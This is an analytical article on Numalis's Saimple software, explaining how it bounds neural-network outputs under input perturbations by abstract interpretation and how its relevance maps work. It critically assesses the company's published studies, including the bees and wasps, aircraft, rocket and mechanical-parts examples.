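# Saimple, Numalis's software for checking the robustness and explaining the decisions of neural networks

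## What Saimple is and which models and data it can analyse

Saimple is a program that the French company Numalis sells for checking machine-learning models. It addresses a weakness that ordinary testing tends to miss, which is that a model can score well on its test data and still change its answer when an input changes slightly. No practical number of tests covers every such change.

Most of these models are neural networks, which perform a long calculation in successive layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A classifier sorts inputs into classes. It computes a score for every class, and its decision is the class with the highest score.

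Numalis' *Image processing* uses the example of an outdoor surveillance camera. Its pictures may be blurred, and rain may leave droplets on the protective glass. Each of these is a perturbation, meaning a change to an input that the model ought to withstand. An engineer can blur the stored test images and run the classifier again, but can't test every variant, because blur varies in strength, droplets can land anywhere, and the two can combine. Even for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel become one step brighter, become one step darker or stay the same gives 3^784 variants, a number with 375 digits. Inputs that vary continuously, such as a pressure or a voltage, have infinitely many variants. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) addresses this situation.

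An engineer would like to establish local robustness, which means that the model's decision stays the same for every permitted perturbation of a given input. Let x be the input, P(x) the set of its permitted variants (including x itself), and s_i(x) the score of class i. If the model assigns x to class c, it is locally robust at x when s_c(x′) > s_i(x′) for every other class i and every x′ in P(x).

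Local robustness means that a model's output is stable, not that it is correct. A model that mistakes a helicopter for a drone, and keeps doing so under every permitted perturbation, is locally robust at that image. Local robustness is also checked one input at a time, so a result for one photograph of a runway applies to another only if the second photograph lies inside the set P(x) of the first.

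A test runs the model on one variant of an input. A single failure shows that the model is not robust at that input, but even a million passes don't rule out failure on an untried variant. A successful proof covers every variant in the set P(x). Numalis' 2025 slide deck *The no-guess company* lists accuracy and similar statistical scores under testing, and stability under proving. It presents proving as an addition to testing, which seems right, since a proof of stability is little use if the model is often wrong.

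### The company and its backers

Numalis is based in Montpellier and in 2025 had the equivalent of 23 full-time staff, three quarters of them engineers and PhDs by its own count. According to Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society’s best interests*, Arnault Ioualalen founded the company in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his doctoral supervisor, to turn his doctoral research into an industrial product. That research dealt with rounding errors, not AI. Computers store most real numbers only approximately, and the errors can pile up over a long calculation until the result is useless. The company's history gives the example of the Patriot missile failure of 25 February 1991, when such an error threw the system off by some 600 metres. According to SATT's *NUMALIS*, the company's first tool automatically found these errors in programs and suggested corrections, and the founders had critical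 avionics code in mind.

This work belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to establish what a program or circuit will do. Analysing a neural network is similar to analysing rounding errors, because a network is also a long numerical calculation, and in both cases the analyst wants to know how much a small uncertainty can grow by the time it reaches the output.

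Saimple still reflects Numalis's older interest in numerical precision. Numalis says it can check whether a network stays robust when its arithmetic becomes less precise, as happens when a model trained with 64-bit numbers has to run on a camera that handles only 16-bit ones. In the company's example, the change reduces the classifier's performance by 3.9%, and using a mixture of precisions avoids the loss. The example is an illustration with no named network or dataset, so the figure is weak evidence about other models.

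Numalis moved into AI with funding from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, for a project called CALVINN. According to Numalis' *Projects Consortium*, the project ran from 2018 to 2020 and aimed to define the first tools that use formal methods to analyse neural networks. Industrial experts from Thales, Safran, Naval Group, Renault, Continental and the missile maker MBDA, among others, took part.

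Numalis (2019) announced on 17 December 2019 that MBDA, which had supported a Numalis pilot site for a few years, was becoming a non-majority shareholder alongside a group of business angels. MBDA made its own announcement on 10 February 2020, the date given in Mönch's *Essential Building Blocks for Validation and Certification*, so later accounts put the start of the partnership in 2020. Neither company gave the size of the stake. MBDA invested because its chief executive, Éric Béranger, expected Numalis to supply building blocks for validating, and eventually certifying, the AI in MBDA's missile systems, as Valpolini (2020) reported in *Numalis and MBDA join forces to build tomorrow’s explainable AI systems*.

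Numalis (2023) reported a larger round of 5 million euros in November 2023, from MBDA again, the venture arms of Safran and of La Banque Postale, and Definvest, a fund of the French armed forces ministry. The same few organisations are therefore sponsors, partners and owners. MBDA took part in CALVINN, sponsored a later project on validating models for defence, and holds shares. Its investment shows that a demanding customer thought the tool was worth putting money into, but its public praise comes from an interested party.

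### One analysis from start to finish

To analyse a classifier that recognises runways in aerial photographs, the example on Numalis' slides, an engineer first saves the trained model in ONNX. Splunk's *AI Toolkit REST endpoints* describes ONNX as a format for exchanging models between machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and sklearn. The file contains the model's structure and weights. Saimple needs both because it is a static analyser, which works from the description of the calculation rather than only observing the calculation as it runs. An outside customer therefore cannot use Saimple to analyse a model that is available only as an online service with private weights.

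Next the engineer picks an input, here one photograph, and a perturbation. Saimple comes with several kinds of noise, and users can define others. For blur, the engineer models the noise with standard software libraries. Droplets are harder to put into a formula, so the engineer draws a mask, an image that marks where and how the droplets cover the picture, and Saimple applies it. A number called delta sets how large a perturbation the analysis has to consider. When delta is zero, the photograph is unchanged.

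Saimple then uses a technique called abstract interpretation to analyse the photograph and all its permitted variants together, and gives the engineer bounds on the network's score for each class. If the bounds show that "runway" scores higher than every other class in every case, the slide labels the result "Guaranteed to classify as runway". The other label, "Not guaranteed to classify as runway", does not establish that the model fails. The older image-processing text is less precise, since it describes a proof of "whether or not" the classifier will be correct.

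The second result is a relevance image, a version of the photograph in which red marks pixels that raised a class's score and blue marks pixels that lowered it. In Numalis's published study of a classifier for flying vehicles, the two results appear side by side. The score for "airliner" is close to 1, and the relevance image highlights clouds and mountains as well as the aircraft.

*Saimple* (2020), a Numalis sales leaflet, says the tool also generates an audit report automatically. Users can export individual charts for their own documentation.

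Saimple can also analyse models that forecast a value instead of choosing a class. Numalis' *Predictive maintenance* describes a network that forecasts the pressure in a device a few minutes ahead and raises an alarm when the forecast crosses a safety threshold. The engineer starts from one recorded signal and describes a family of variants, with more noise, a different frequency, or a trend that grows faster or slower. Saimple returns bounds on the forecast for the whole family. If the whole range lies above the threshold, every variant triggers the alarm. If the range extends to both sides of the threshold, a slightly different signal might have produced no alarm, and the engineer needs to examine the case further. The same method gives a most pessimistic value for the remaining life of a part. In both cases the bounds apply only to the network's predictions, and the actual pump or engine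 may behave differently from any of them.

### Ways of running it

Engineers can use Saimple through a graphical interface or call it from their own programs through an API, a set of commands that other software can send. The API is useful for large validation datasets, which may hold thousands of images that each need their own analysis. A script can run these analyses in a batch and repeat them whenever the model changes. Users can also set how many processor threads and how much memory Saimple uses.

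Numalis first sold Saimple as software for the customer's own machines, with a client program for workstations and a server version for Linux. Numalis' older sales page, *Licensing and services*, listed a hosted service as "coming soon". The current product page, *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation*, puts the hosted version first, with access by web browser or API, and offers the on-premises version for customers with strict security requirements. A missile maker, for example, is unlikely to upload its target-recognition network to another company's server. Numalis also reports that Saimple is available within watsonx.governance, IBM's product for overseeing AI models.

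### Which models and which data

Numalis dates few of its documents, so the order in which support for different models arrived has to come partly from their contents. The licensing page is the oldest of them. It names TensorFlow 1 and Keras 2.2.4 as the frameworks whose models Saimple accepts through ONNX, and since TensorFlow 2 came out in September 2019, the text probably goes back to about that time. Numalis lists four kinds of network there:

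- feed-forward networks, in which data passes through the layers once, from input to output
- convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns
- recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory of earlier steps
- residual networks, which add shortcuts around layers so that developers can train deeper models

The sales leaflet came next. It is dated 2020 but mentions a report published in 2021 and a standard still expected in 2023, so the text was written or revised between 2021 and 2023. It adds support vector machines (SVMs) to the models Saimple can analyse. SVMs are an older kind of classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin. The addition is consistent with VALERIA, a 2021–2022 project in which MBDA asked Numalis to help validate SVMs and neural networks for defence use.

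By 2025 the slides also listed object detectors, decision trees and random forests. A detector finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each, so it outputs positions as well as classes. Numalis worked with the French railway company SNCF from 2021 to 2023 on detectors of railway signalling panels. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of threshold questions ("is the income above 30,000?"), and a random forest takes a vote among many trees. Robustness matters for trees and forests too, because a very small change to an input near a threshold can send it down a different branch.

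Numalis says Saimple can analyse images, time series and tables. For images, it lists classification, detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and industrial quality control. For time series, it lists predictive maintenance, anomaly detection, acoustic monitoring and medical diagnosis, and for tables, financial scoring and finding patterns. In a time-series example, *Studying the robustness of models trained on synthetic data*, from partner company Octopize, reports that Saimple found the same unstable areas in two heartbeat classifiers, one trained on real recordings and the other on artificial ones.

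The exception is language, which the slides mark as "on going R&D", with conversational AI, speech-to-text and summarising reports as the intended uses. Text is difficult partly because it has no obvious counterpart to a slight blur or a 1% increase in a pixel's brightness. A word is either replaced or not, and one replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence. There is no sign that this has changed since the slides. Business France's *Numalis*, a company profile for the VivaTech trade fair in June 2026, presents Saimple as a range of tools for proving robustness and explainability and names no new type of model.

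The list also omits transformers, the architecture behind current large language models and many recent vision models. Some detectors are transformers too, so the entry "detectors" does not make clear which ones Saimple can handle. Nor does ONNX support show that Saimple can analyse transformers. The format can store them, but an analyser also needs a sound rule for bounding each operation inside the model. The published list covers models for perception, prediction and scoring, so a buyer with a transformer would have to ask whether Saimple supports it.

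The same buyer would also need to ask about size and speed. Numalis calls the product "highly scalable", but neither the slides nor the product page gives the largest network it has analysed, how long an analysis takes, or how often it reaches a guarantee on a standard set of problems. These figures matter more here than for most software because scale is the field's main obstacle. As networks get larger, analyses become slower or their bounds become too loose to prove anything. Developers of comparable tools have published more. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes the abstractions behind PyRAT, which is also based on abstract interpretation, and reports its second place in VNN-Comp 2024, a competition between neural-network verification tools. With no such result for Saimple, a customer can find out how well it handles a particular model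 only by trying it.

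## How Saimple bounds a model's outputs under perturbation

Saimple's guarantees come from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the theory in 1977 for ordinary software, and Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied it to neural networks in their 2018 paper *AI2*. In one of their examples, the perturbation may brighten any of the 84 bright pixels in a picture of the digit 8, which allows more than 10^1154 different pictures. A single run of their analyser proved that a convolutional network classifies all of them as an 8.

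Numalis draws the same procedure on its slides. It has four steps:

1. **Enclose the inputs.** The analyser builds a geometric shape that contains the original input and all its permitted variants. If every pixel may change by up to delta, the simplest such shape is a box with one dimension per pixel.
2. **Push the shape through the layers.** Each layer has a rule that turns one shape into another. The new shape must contain everything the layer could produce from any point in the old one.
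3. **Read off the bounds.** The final shape gives a lowest possible score L_i and a highest possible score U_i for each class i.
4. **Compare the classes.** If L_c is greater than U_i for every other class i, then class c wins for every permitted variant. Saimple calls this dominance.

The proof depends on the second step, which may produce shapes larger than necessary but never smaller. The last shape is therefore an over-approximation, which contains every real output and perhaps some that can't occur. For any permitted variant, the real score of class c is at least L_c and that of class i is at most U_i, so if L_c is greater than U_i, class c scores higher than class i on every permitted variant.

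The proof covers only the perturbations that the engineer models in the first step. If the engineer's model of rain omits large droplets, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Numalis' *Neural network validation* acknowledges that modelling perturbations is hard and takes expertise that few of a customer's staff usually have.

### A small example by hand

The following example network is small enough to check by hand and is not a model that Numalis has analysed. It has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, and each may vary by up to delta. ReLU, the most common non-linear function in such networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

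- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score A = h1 + h2 and score B = h1 − h2

With no perturbation, A scores 2 and B scores 1. The simplest analysis uses intervals, keeping only a minimum and a maximum for each number. At delta 0.1, x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6, so h1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and h2 between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding and subtracting these ranges gives a range for each score.

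| | Intervals, delta 0.1 | Intervals, delta 0.2 | True range, delta 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Score B | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

At delta 0.1, the lowest value of A (1.6) is above the highest value of B (1.4), so A is dominant. At delta 0.2, the intervals overlap and the analysis can't prove that A is dominant, even though A is still always larger than B. A − B equals 2 × h2, which is positive whenever x1 is larger than x2, and here x1 is at least 0.8 while x2 is at most 0.7.

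The interval analysis fails because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. Its highest value for B, 1.8, combines h1 = 1.9 with h2 = 0.1. These can't occur together, because h1 = 1.9 requires x1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.1 requires x1 = 0.8.

In general, interval analysis gives A a score of at least 2 − 4 × delta and B a score of at most 1 + 4 × delta, so it certifies A only when delta is below 0.125. The true limit is 0.25, where both inputs can reach 0.75 and the scores tie. Between those two values the network is robust, but interval analysis can't prove it.

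### Shapes that track shared inputs

A zonotope avoids this mistake by recording where each uncertainty came from. It writes every number as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. At delta 0.2 the inputs become x1 = 1 + 0.2ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.2ε2, and the next layer gives

- h1 = 1.5 + 0.2ε1 + 0.2ε2
- h2 = 0.5 + 0.2ε1 − 0.2ε2

Adding these cancels ε2 and gives A = 2 + 0.4ε1, while subtracting them cancels ε1 and gives B = 1 + 0.4ε2. These expressions give exactly the true ranges in the table, and the analyser can certify A up to 0.25 using zonotopes.

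The example is easy for zonotopes because neither ReLU receives a negative number. If the input to a ReLU can have either sign, the function bends within the input range, so the analyser has to enclose it in a parallelogram and add a new noise symbol. *Scaling-up the Analysis of Neural Networks by Affine Forms* (Soualah, Martel and Abide, 2023) works through the case x = 1 + 2ε1 + 3ε2, which ranges from −4 to 6. The paper's rule turns this into 1.8 + 1.2ε1 + 1.8ε2 + 1.2ε3, which can fall as low as −2.4, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

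DeepPoly, the system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, handles the bend differently. It gives each neuron one upper and one lower bound written as linear formulas in earlier neurons, along with a plain interval. Their own example happens to have the same first layer as the network above, but lets both inputs range from −1 to 1, so that both ReLUs bend. DeepPoly bounds h1 by 0.5 × (x1 + x2) + 1 and h2 by 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 1. In the sum x2 cancels, leaving x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Working out the other methods on the same layer gives this comparison:

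| Method | Bounds on h1 + h2 |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 |
| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 |
| True range | 0 to 2 |

No method finds the true maximum, and zonotopes have a worse lower bound than intervals. This is one reason to run several kinds of shape together, as PyRAT does. Lemesle and colleagues intersect the results at each ReLU with those of an interval analysis, which takes little compute.

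Tracking shared inputs is slow. Soualah and colleagues use one noise symbol per pixel, or 50,176 symbols for a 224-by-224 image. On a laptop, their standard analysis of a fully connected network with 575,050 parameters took 13,000 seconds, over three and a half hours, for an image of only 28 by 28 pixels. Dividing the image into four blocks and adding noise to one at a time cut this to 5,700 seconds. They prove that the block results add up to the full result for a network's linear operations, but the proof does not extend to ReLU, so the faster method is not proven to match the standard analysis on networks that use ReLU.

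Numalis does not seem to have published which of these shapes Saimple uses. Its product page mentions only "abstract interpretations", and no paper naming Saimple's shapes has turned up. The closest is the paper by Soualah and colleagues, including Numalis co-founder Martel, who lists the company as one of his affiliations. It uses affine forms, the formulas that define zonotopes, but never mentions Saimple. Saimple may therefore use zonotopes, but this is only a reasonable guess.

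### When there is no guarantee

The label "Not guaranteed to classify as runway" can mean either that the network changes its answer for some permitted variant, or that the network is stable but the bounds are too loose to prove it, as in the small example at delta 0.2. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* explains that its function likewise returns "unproven" in both cases.

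Other tools try to distinguish a false property from one they merely failed to prove. PyRAT runs the network on random variants of the input and on adversarial attacks, which are inputs that an algorithm has tuned to cause a mistake. If any of these changes the decision, PyRAT reports the property as false and returns the counterexample. It reports "unknown" only when it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.

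PyRAT can also split a hard problem into easier ones. In the small example at delta 0.2, splitting the range of each input into five equal parts produces 25 boxes, and plain intervals are enough to prove that A wins in every one. Splitting all 784 pixels of a small image this way would produce 5^784 boxes, so practical tools have to choose carefully what to split.

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the exact solver Marabou on two networks that detect faults in satellite reaction wheels. The networks were small enough, with a single hidden layer of ten neurons each, that Marabou always returned either a proof of robustness or a counterexample.

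The Numalis slides show no separate verdict for a proven failure, so an engineer who sees "not guaranteed" has to investigate further, for instance by attacking the model at that input.

### Delta max and the sign-language study

Testing one delta reveals little about how much larger it could be, so Saimple also looks for delta max, the delta above which it can no longer guarantee dominance for a given input. It uses a bisection search, which starts with a low and a high delta, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the guarantee disappears. In the small example, an interval analysis starting from 0.1 and 0.2 would fail at 0.15 and 0.125, succeed at 0.1125, and converge on 0.125. Each test halves the range, so ten tests shrink it about a thousandfold.

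Numalis used delta max to compare two classifiers that recognise the digits 0 to 9 in photographs of sign language. It trained the "Original" model on the ordinary dataset. For the "Augmented" model, it tripled the size of the dataset by varying the brightness of the training images, but did not change the validation and test images. The Augmented model had the lower loss (0.0704 against 0.1200) and the higher accuracy (0.999 against 0.9878). The accuracies are close, as Numalis says, but the Original model makes around ten times as many mistakes.

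Numalis then took ten images, one for each digit, and searched for delta max between 0.00001 and 0.001. The Augmented model had the higher delta max on all ten, and it was about twice as large on average. Augmentation hardly changed the scores for one image, but for another it lowered the score of the correct class, 3, and raised the score of class 4.

Ten wins out of ten is decent evidence about the direction of the effect, since if the models were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. The factor of two is much less certain because it is an average over ten images from one training run of each model. Different images or a second training run could easily change it.

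Delta max is also an imperfect measure of robustness because it depends on the analyser as well as the network. In the small example, the same network has a delta max of 0.125 with intervals and 0.25 with zonotopes. Either value is only a lower limit on how much perturbation the network withstands. Brightness augmentation may have made the second model more stable. It may also have changed the weights in a way that keeps Saimple's bounds tighter, for example by leaving fewer ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative, and this could account for part of the doubling. Attacking both models just above their delta max would help to separate the two explanations, but Numalis reports no such test.

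The perturbations are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a delta of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The study is useful for comparing the two models, but it doesn't show whether either is robust to shadows or a dirty lens.

### Robustness maps and the heartbeat study

Saimple can display stability across a validation dataset as a robustness map. Each data point is a dot, bluer if stable and yellower if unstable. An engineer can inspect a single dot to see its label and delta max, which are 0 and 0.00225 in the example on the Numalis slides. The map is most useful where yellow dots cluster, because they may point to a kind of input that needs more training data. Each result covers only the neighbourhood of its own dot, so a blue region is weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

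The matching unstable areas that Octopize reported for its two heartbeat classifiers are yellow regions on such maps. Comparing maps this way is a sensible use of Saimple because a map would show whether synthetic data had moved a model's weak spots to a different kind of heartbeat, which average accuracy might not show.

Octopize further concludes that if one model is compliant, the other will count as compliant too, but this doesn't follow. Two maps can look alike while the delta max values behind them differ, and a regulator would also want to know about accuracy on real patients. Noëmie Rodriguez of Numalis says in the same text that the metrics "remained comparable", but Octopize publishes neither the metrics nor the number of heartbeats. Both companies also have a product that the result could help sell.

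### Bounds on numerical predictions

A model that predicts a quantity has no competing classes, so dominance does not apply, and the analysis ends with the third step. Numalis gives the example of a model that predicts remaining life for a car-rental company. Simulating many variants of a sensor signal gives a range of estimates, but another variant might produce an estimate outside that range. The formal bounds contain the estimates for all the variants.

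Loose bounds make the plan more expensive, but no less safe. Suppose that score A in the small example were a forecast of a part's remaining life, in thousands of hours. At delta 0.1, intervals give bounds of 1,600 and 2,400 hours, and zonotopes give bounds of 1,800 and 2,200. A cautious company would replace the same part 200 hours sooner if it used intervals instead of zonotopes.

The car-rental company is imaginary, and Numalis doesn't report a network, a delta or the width of the bounds. It also doesn't say how wide a range is acceptable. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, makes this part of the requirement. The engineer sets a lower and an upper limit around the original prediction, and the model passes at that point only if every output stays between them. Her diagrams use a 5% variation of the input.

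Processing the data before it reaches the network can also be an obstacle. Longuet and colleagues wanted to cover noise, drift, scaling and missing data in their satellite signals, but their system first converts each signal into histograms, and they could not carry the full set of variants through that conversion. Their formal proofs therefore cover only the networks. Saimple's analysis would likewise leave out any data preparation done outside the ONNX file.

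### Comparison with other verifiers

Saimple does not seem to appear in any public comparison of verification tools. Lemesle and colleagues leave it out of their survey of related tools, which they describe as non-exhaustive. They include alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting and won every VNN-Comp from 2021 to 2024. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024.

PyRAT's developers also explain how it handles rounding errors, which can make a proof that holds in exact arithmetic fail slightly on a real machine. PyRAT can prevent this by rounding each bound outward, but only on ordinary processors, and users can turn this off for speed. Given Numalis's history, Saimple probably accounts for rounding too, but the product page and the slides don't explain how.

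EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report for the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes abstract interpretation as an incomplete method with an inherent trade-off between precision and scale. It also finds that most formal tools are still academic, with a few industrial ones starting to emerge. Numalis wrote the report with Airbus Protect and the French testing laboratory LNE. According to Numalis's *MLEAP project*, the company was responsible for the work on robustness, so the report isn't an independent assessment of Saimple.

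## How Saimple shows what a decision rested on

A classifier can be stable and still reach its answers for a bad reason. If it recognises airliners by the horizon behind them, noise may never change its decision, and a proof of local robustness would not reveal the mistake. Numalis offers relevance as a way to find such faults. Relevance marks in red or blue the pixels that raise or lower a class's score, and the same pixel can be red for one class and blue for another.

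In its study of a classifier for flying vehicles, Numalis describes two displays. One lays the coloured pixels over the photograph with adjustable transparency. The other starts with the most influential pixels and adds weaker ones as the engineer lowers a threshold. The threshold can greatly affect what the engineer notices. In a Numalis study of machine parts, one model's strongest pixels seemed to be in the right place, and suspicious spots appeared only when weaker pixels were added.

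According to Numalis, relevance tends to look fuzzy in a poorly trained model and to form recognisable shapes in a better one. It calls the result an anomaly when the model picks the right class but the most relevant pixels lie outside the object. It adds that odd-looking relevance isn't always an anomaly, because some models work differently from people. So a relevance image can only suggest a fault, and an engineer has to edit the input or retrain the model and see what changes to confirm it.

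### How Saimple might compute relevance

Numalis lists relevance under formal methods and "proving" in its slides, and promises "direct correlations" between the decision and the inputs in a brochure. The slides, brochure and product page give no formula, and no published account of the calculation has been found, so it is unclear which of several possible meanings of relevance applies.

The small network from the previous section shows how gradient methods differ from layer-wise relevance propagation. Near x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, score A equals 2 × x1 and score B equals 2 × x2. Gradient methods measure how fast a score changes when an input changes slightly, which for score A gives 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides the score among the inputs, so x1 receives all of A's 2 points. The methods agree here, but they can disagree about a black pixel with the value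 0. Its gradient may be large, but the basic version of relevance propagation gives it no share of the score.

Saimple might also compute relevance from its abstract shapes. At delta 0.2 the zonotope for score A was 2 + 0.4ε1, and the 0.4 measures the influence of x1 over the whole set of permitted inputs. This would fit the "formal" label. But in a larger network, the analyser approximates each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive, so these numbers would partly reflect the over-approximation rather than the network. Without the formula, an engineer can't tell which measure of relevance the colours represent, or whether they depend on delta.

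All three methods leave x2 blank in the map for A, even though x2 affects whether A wins. Raising x2 to 1 leaves A's score at 2 but raises B's to 2, so A is no longer ahead. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and criticises existing evaluations for concentrating on the first question. A Saimple user who wants to know why one class beat another should therefore look at the relevance for both classes.

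Numalis' *Design improvement* claims that engineers can see at each layer how and why a result is made, but the three studies below show relevance only on input images.

### Bees and wasps

For its first example, Numalis deliberately trained a flawed classifier, as its *Training improvement* describes. The training set had 2,469 photographs of bees in nature and 2,816 of wasps in laboratories or other artificial settings, such as a jar or a plate, so the background alone was enough to separate the classes. Numalis then tested the model on four images, one for each combination of insect and setting. The model classified the two familiar combinations correctly and the two swapped ones incorrectly. It gave the wasp in nature a very high score for "bee", and the relevance covered flowers and other scenery as well as the insect's body.

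The swapped images would have exposed this bias without Saimple. Relevance could still help an engineer who hadn't planted the bias and so didn't know to swap the background. This study can't test Numalis's claim that such a bias is very difficult to detect without a tool like Saimple, because the people reading the relevance images already knew about the bias.

For the second model, Numalis used 3,183 images of each class, covering both settings. After 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, the model was right 80% of the time. It classified all four test images correctly, and the relevance had moved towards the insects. In the image of a wasp in nature, parts of the flower were still relevant after 1 and 15 epochs, and no class was dominant.

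Numalis attributes the biased model's higher score on its validation data to the easy background cue, which is probably right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that validation images often share the false cues of the training images, which inflates accuracy. Numalis could have checked this by scoring both models on the same balanced set, but it reports no such comparison. Its four test images are weak evidence that the correction worked, since guessing by coin toss would get all four right one time in sixteen. Numalis nevertheless concludes that Saimple made it possible to ensure that the corrected model was no longer biased.

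In the photograph of a bee in the laboratory, many relevant points lay on the petiole, the insect's narrow waist, which is much thinner in wasps. Numalis says this "proves" that the model has learned fundamental characteristics that distinguish bees from wasps. It doesn't prove that, because relevance shows at most that pixels in that area influenced the score in that picture. The model might respond to the width of the waist, or to a dark edge or a shadow in the same place. Numalis could test this by thinning the waist in many bee photographs and checking whether the score for "wasp" rises.

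### Aircraft and rockets

In the flying-vehicle study, one photograph showed an airliner in front of mountains and clouds, and the most intense relevance followed the outline of the mountains. Numalis found other white aircraft in the dataset against similar backgrounds, with a boundary between the sky and land or cloud. It then replaced the top of the photograph with a uniform colour, which removed the aircraft, but the model still classified the image as "airliner". When Numalis made the bottom uniform too, the classification stayed the same, and the only relevant pixels lay on the border between the two flat areas.

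This is the most convincing test in the three studies, because an aircraft that isn't in the picture can't have caused the answer. The evidence that the horizon caused it is a little weaker. Numalis mentions no "none of these" class, so the model presumably has to output a vehicle class even when the picture is two blocks of colour, and "airliner" may be its usual output for strange pictures. An engineer could distinguish between the two explanations by placing a helicopter in front of the same mountains and checking whether the "airliner" score rises. Numalis suggests standardising the backgrounds of the training images and then re-evaluating the model, but doesn't report doing either.

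In the rocket example, relevance did not clearly reveal the problem. The score for "rocket" was above 0.9, most of the relevant pixels lay on the rocket, and Numalis saw no strong anomaly. It found the problem by examining the dataset, in which white rockets with white flames rise vertically into a blue sky. The network also classified an artificial picture with those features as a rocket, so a vertical white trace on a blue background was enough to get that label.

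Numalis then removed the flame from the original photograph. The model still classified the image as "rocket", but the score for that class fell to 0.6 and "missile" became a strong alternative. When Numalis tilted the flameless rocket by 45 degrees, the classification changed to "missile". All the missiles in the dataset were tilted, so the model had probably learned to distinguish the two classes partly by angle.

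The relevance map did not reveal this because the right pixels were already red. It shows which parts of the picture influence the decision, but not whether the decision depends on the rocket's angle. A map that highlights the right pixels is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right thing. The tilt test is also limited, because Numalis tilted only the rocket without a flame, whose score had already dropped to 0.6. A rocket with its flame might still have been recognized at the same tilt.

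### Mechanical parts

The third study, Numalis' *Data augmentation*, began with an unplanned failure. Numalis trained a network to recognise nuts, bolts, washers and locating pins from 1,904 computer-generated images of each. The network reached almost 95% accuracy on the validation data and 87.5% on a sample of 24 images from the dataset. On 24 images from the internet, it got 5 right (20.8%), while guessing would average 6. The relevance appeared in spots scattered over the image rather than on the part.

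Numalis suspected an invisible copyright watermark. The company separated the images into their eight bit layers, since a watermark can be hidden in the least significant bit, and varied their contrast, brightness and colour. Neither check revealed anything. It then changed the training images in ways that should damage a hidden watermark, and trained new models on them.

| Training images | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on internet images | Spots in the relevance |
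|---|---|---|---|
| Original | almost 95% | 20.8% | yes |
| Greyscale | no figure | 30% | yes, among weaker pixels |
| Black and white | about 80% | 45% | no |
| Augmented with flips, rotations and shifts | 86% | no figure | no |

The improvements are small in absolute terms. If Numalis used the same 24 internet images throughout, greyscale led to about two more correct answers and black and white to about six more.

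They don't single out a watermark either. Converting an image to pure black and white would destroy a faint mark, but it also destroys shading, texture and colour, any of which might differ between generated images and photographs. Flips and shifts would disrupt a mark in a fixed position, but they also discourage a network from memorising positions. Numalis doesn't discuss the fact that a watermark identical on every image can't help a model tell a nut from a bolt, so the hypothesis works only if the mark differed between the classes. Numalis could have covered up the parts and trained a model on what remained. Accuracy well above 25% would have shown that something outside the part, visible or not, identified the class.

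Numalis says that the measurement bias, its name for a false cue introduced when data are collected or stored, "has been completely removed". Its evidence is that the spots disappeared, but the rocket example shows why that isn't enough. The augmented model still had difficulty with real images, which Numalis blames on a different problem, the lack of photographs of real parts in the training set. That may well be right, but the missing photographs could also explain much of the original failure without any watermark.

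### When relevance images mislead

Researchers call such images attribution maps or saliency maps, and have found several ways a convincing map can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some maps still look plausible after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Such maps can't be explaining what the model learned. Saimple's relevance changed between epochs 1 and 30 in the wasp example, which is mildly reassuring. A customer could run the full test by randomising a model's weights in the ONNX file and comparing the relevance images before and after.

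The best-known success of attribution maps involved a classifier of horses and cars. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that a map highlighted a photographer's watermark, then found that the watermark was specific to one class. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the lesson many people drew from this, that strongly highlighted features are informative for the task. According to its full title, a feature's salience drives explanations. This criticism applies directly to the bee's waist, which may be highlighted because it is visually prominent. Numalis's watermark theory resembles the horse case, but nobody found a watermark.

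People can also misread a map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that if a model relies on a false cue and the map correctly highlights it, users may call the map bad because they expected something else. The opposite error seems at least as likely, with users trusting a model because the map matches their expectations. Numalis's *Training improvement*, a general product page with the same title as the bee study, lists a similar problem called observer bias, in which people see what they want to see in the data. The risk is greater when the reader is not an engineer. Numalis also proposes relevance as a way for health professionals to understand why a model diagnosed pneumonia from a child's chest X-ray. A doctor who sees red over a lung may find the diagnosis more credible, although the model could be using the lung in a medically meaningless way.

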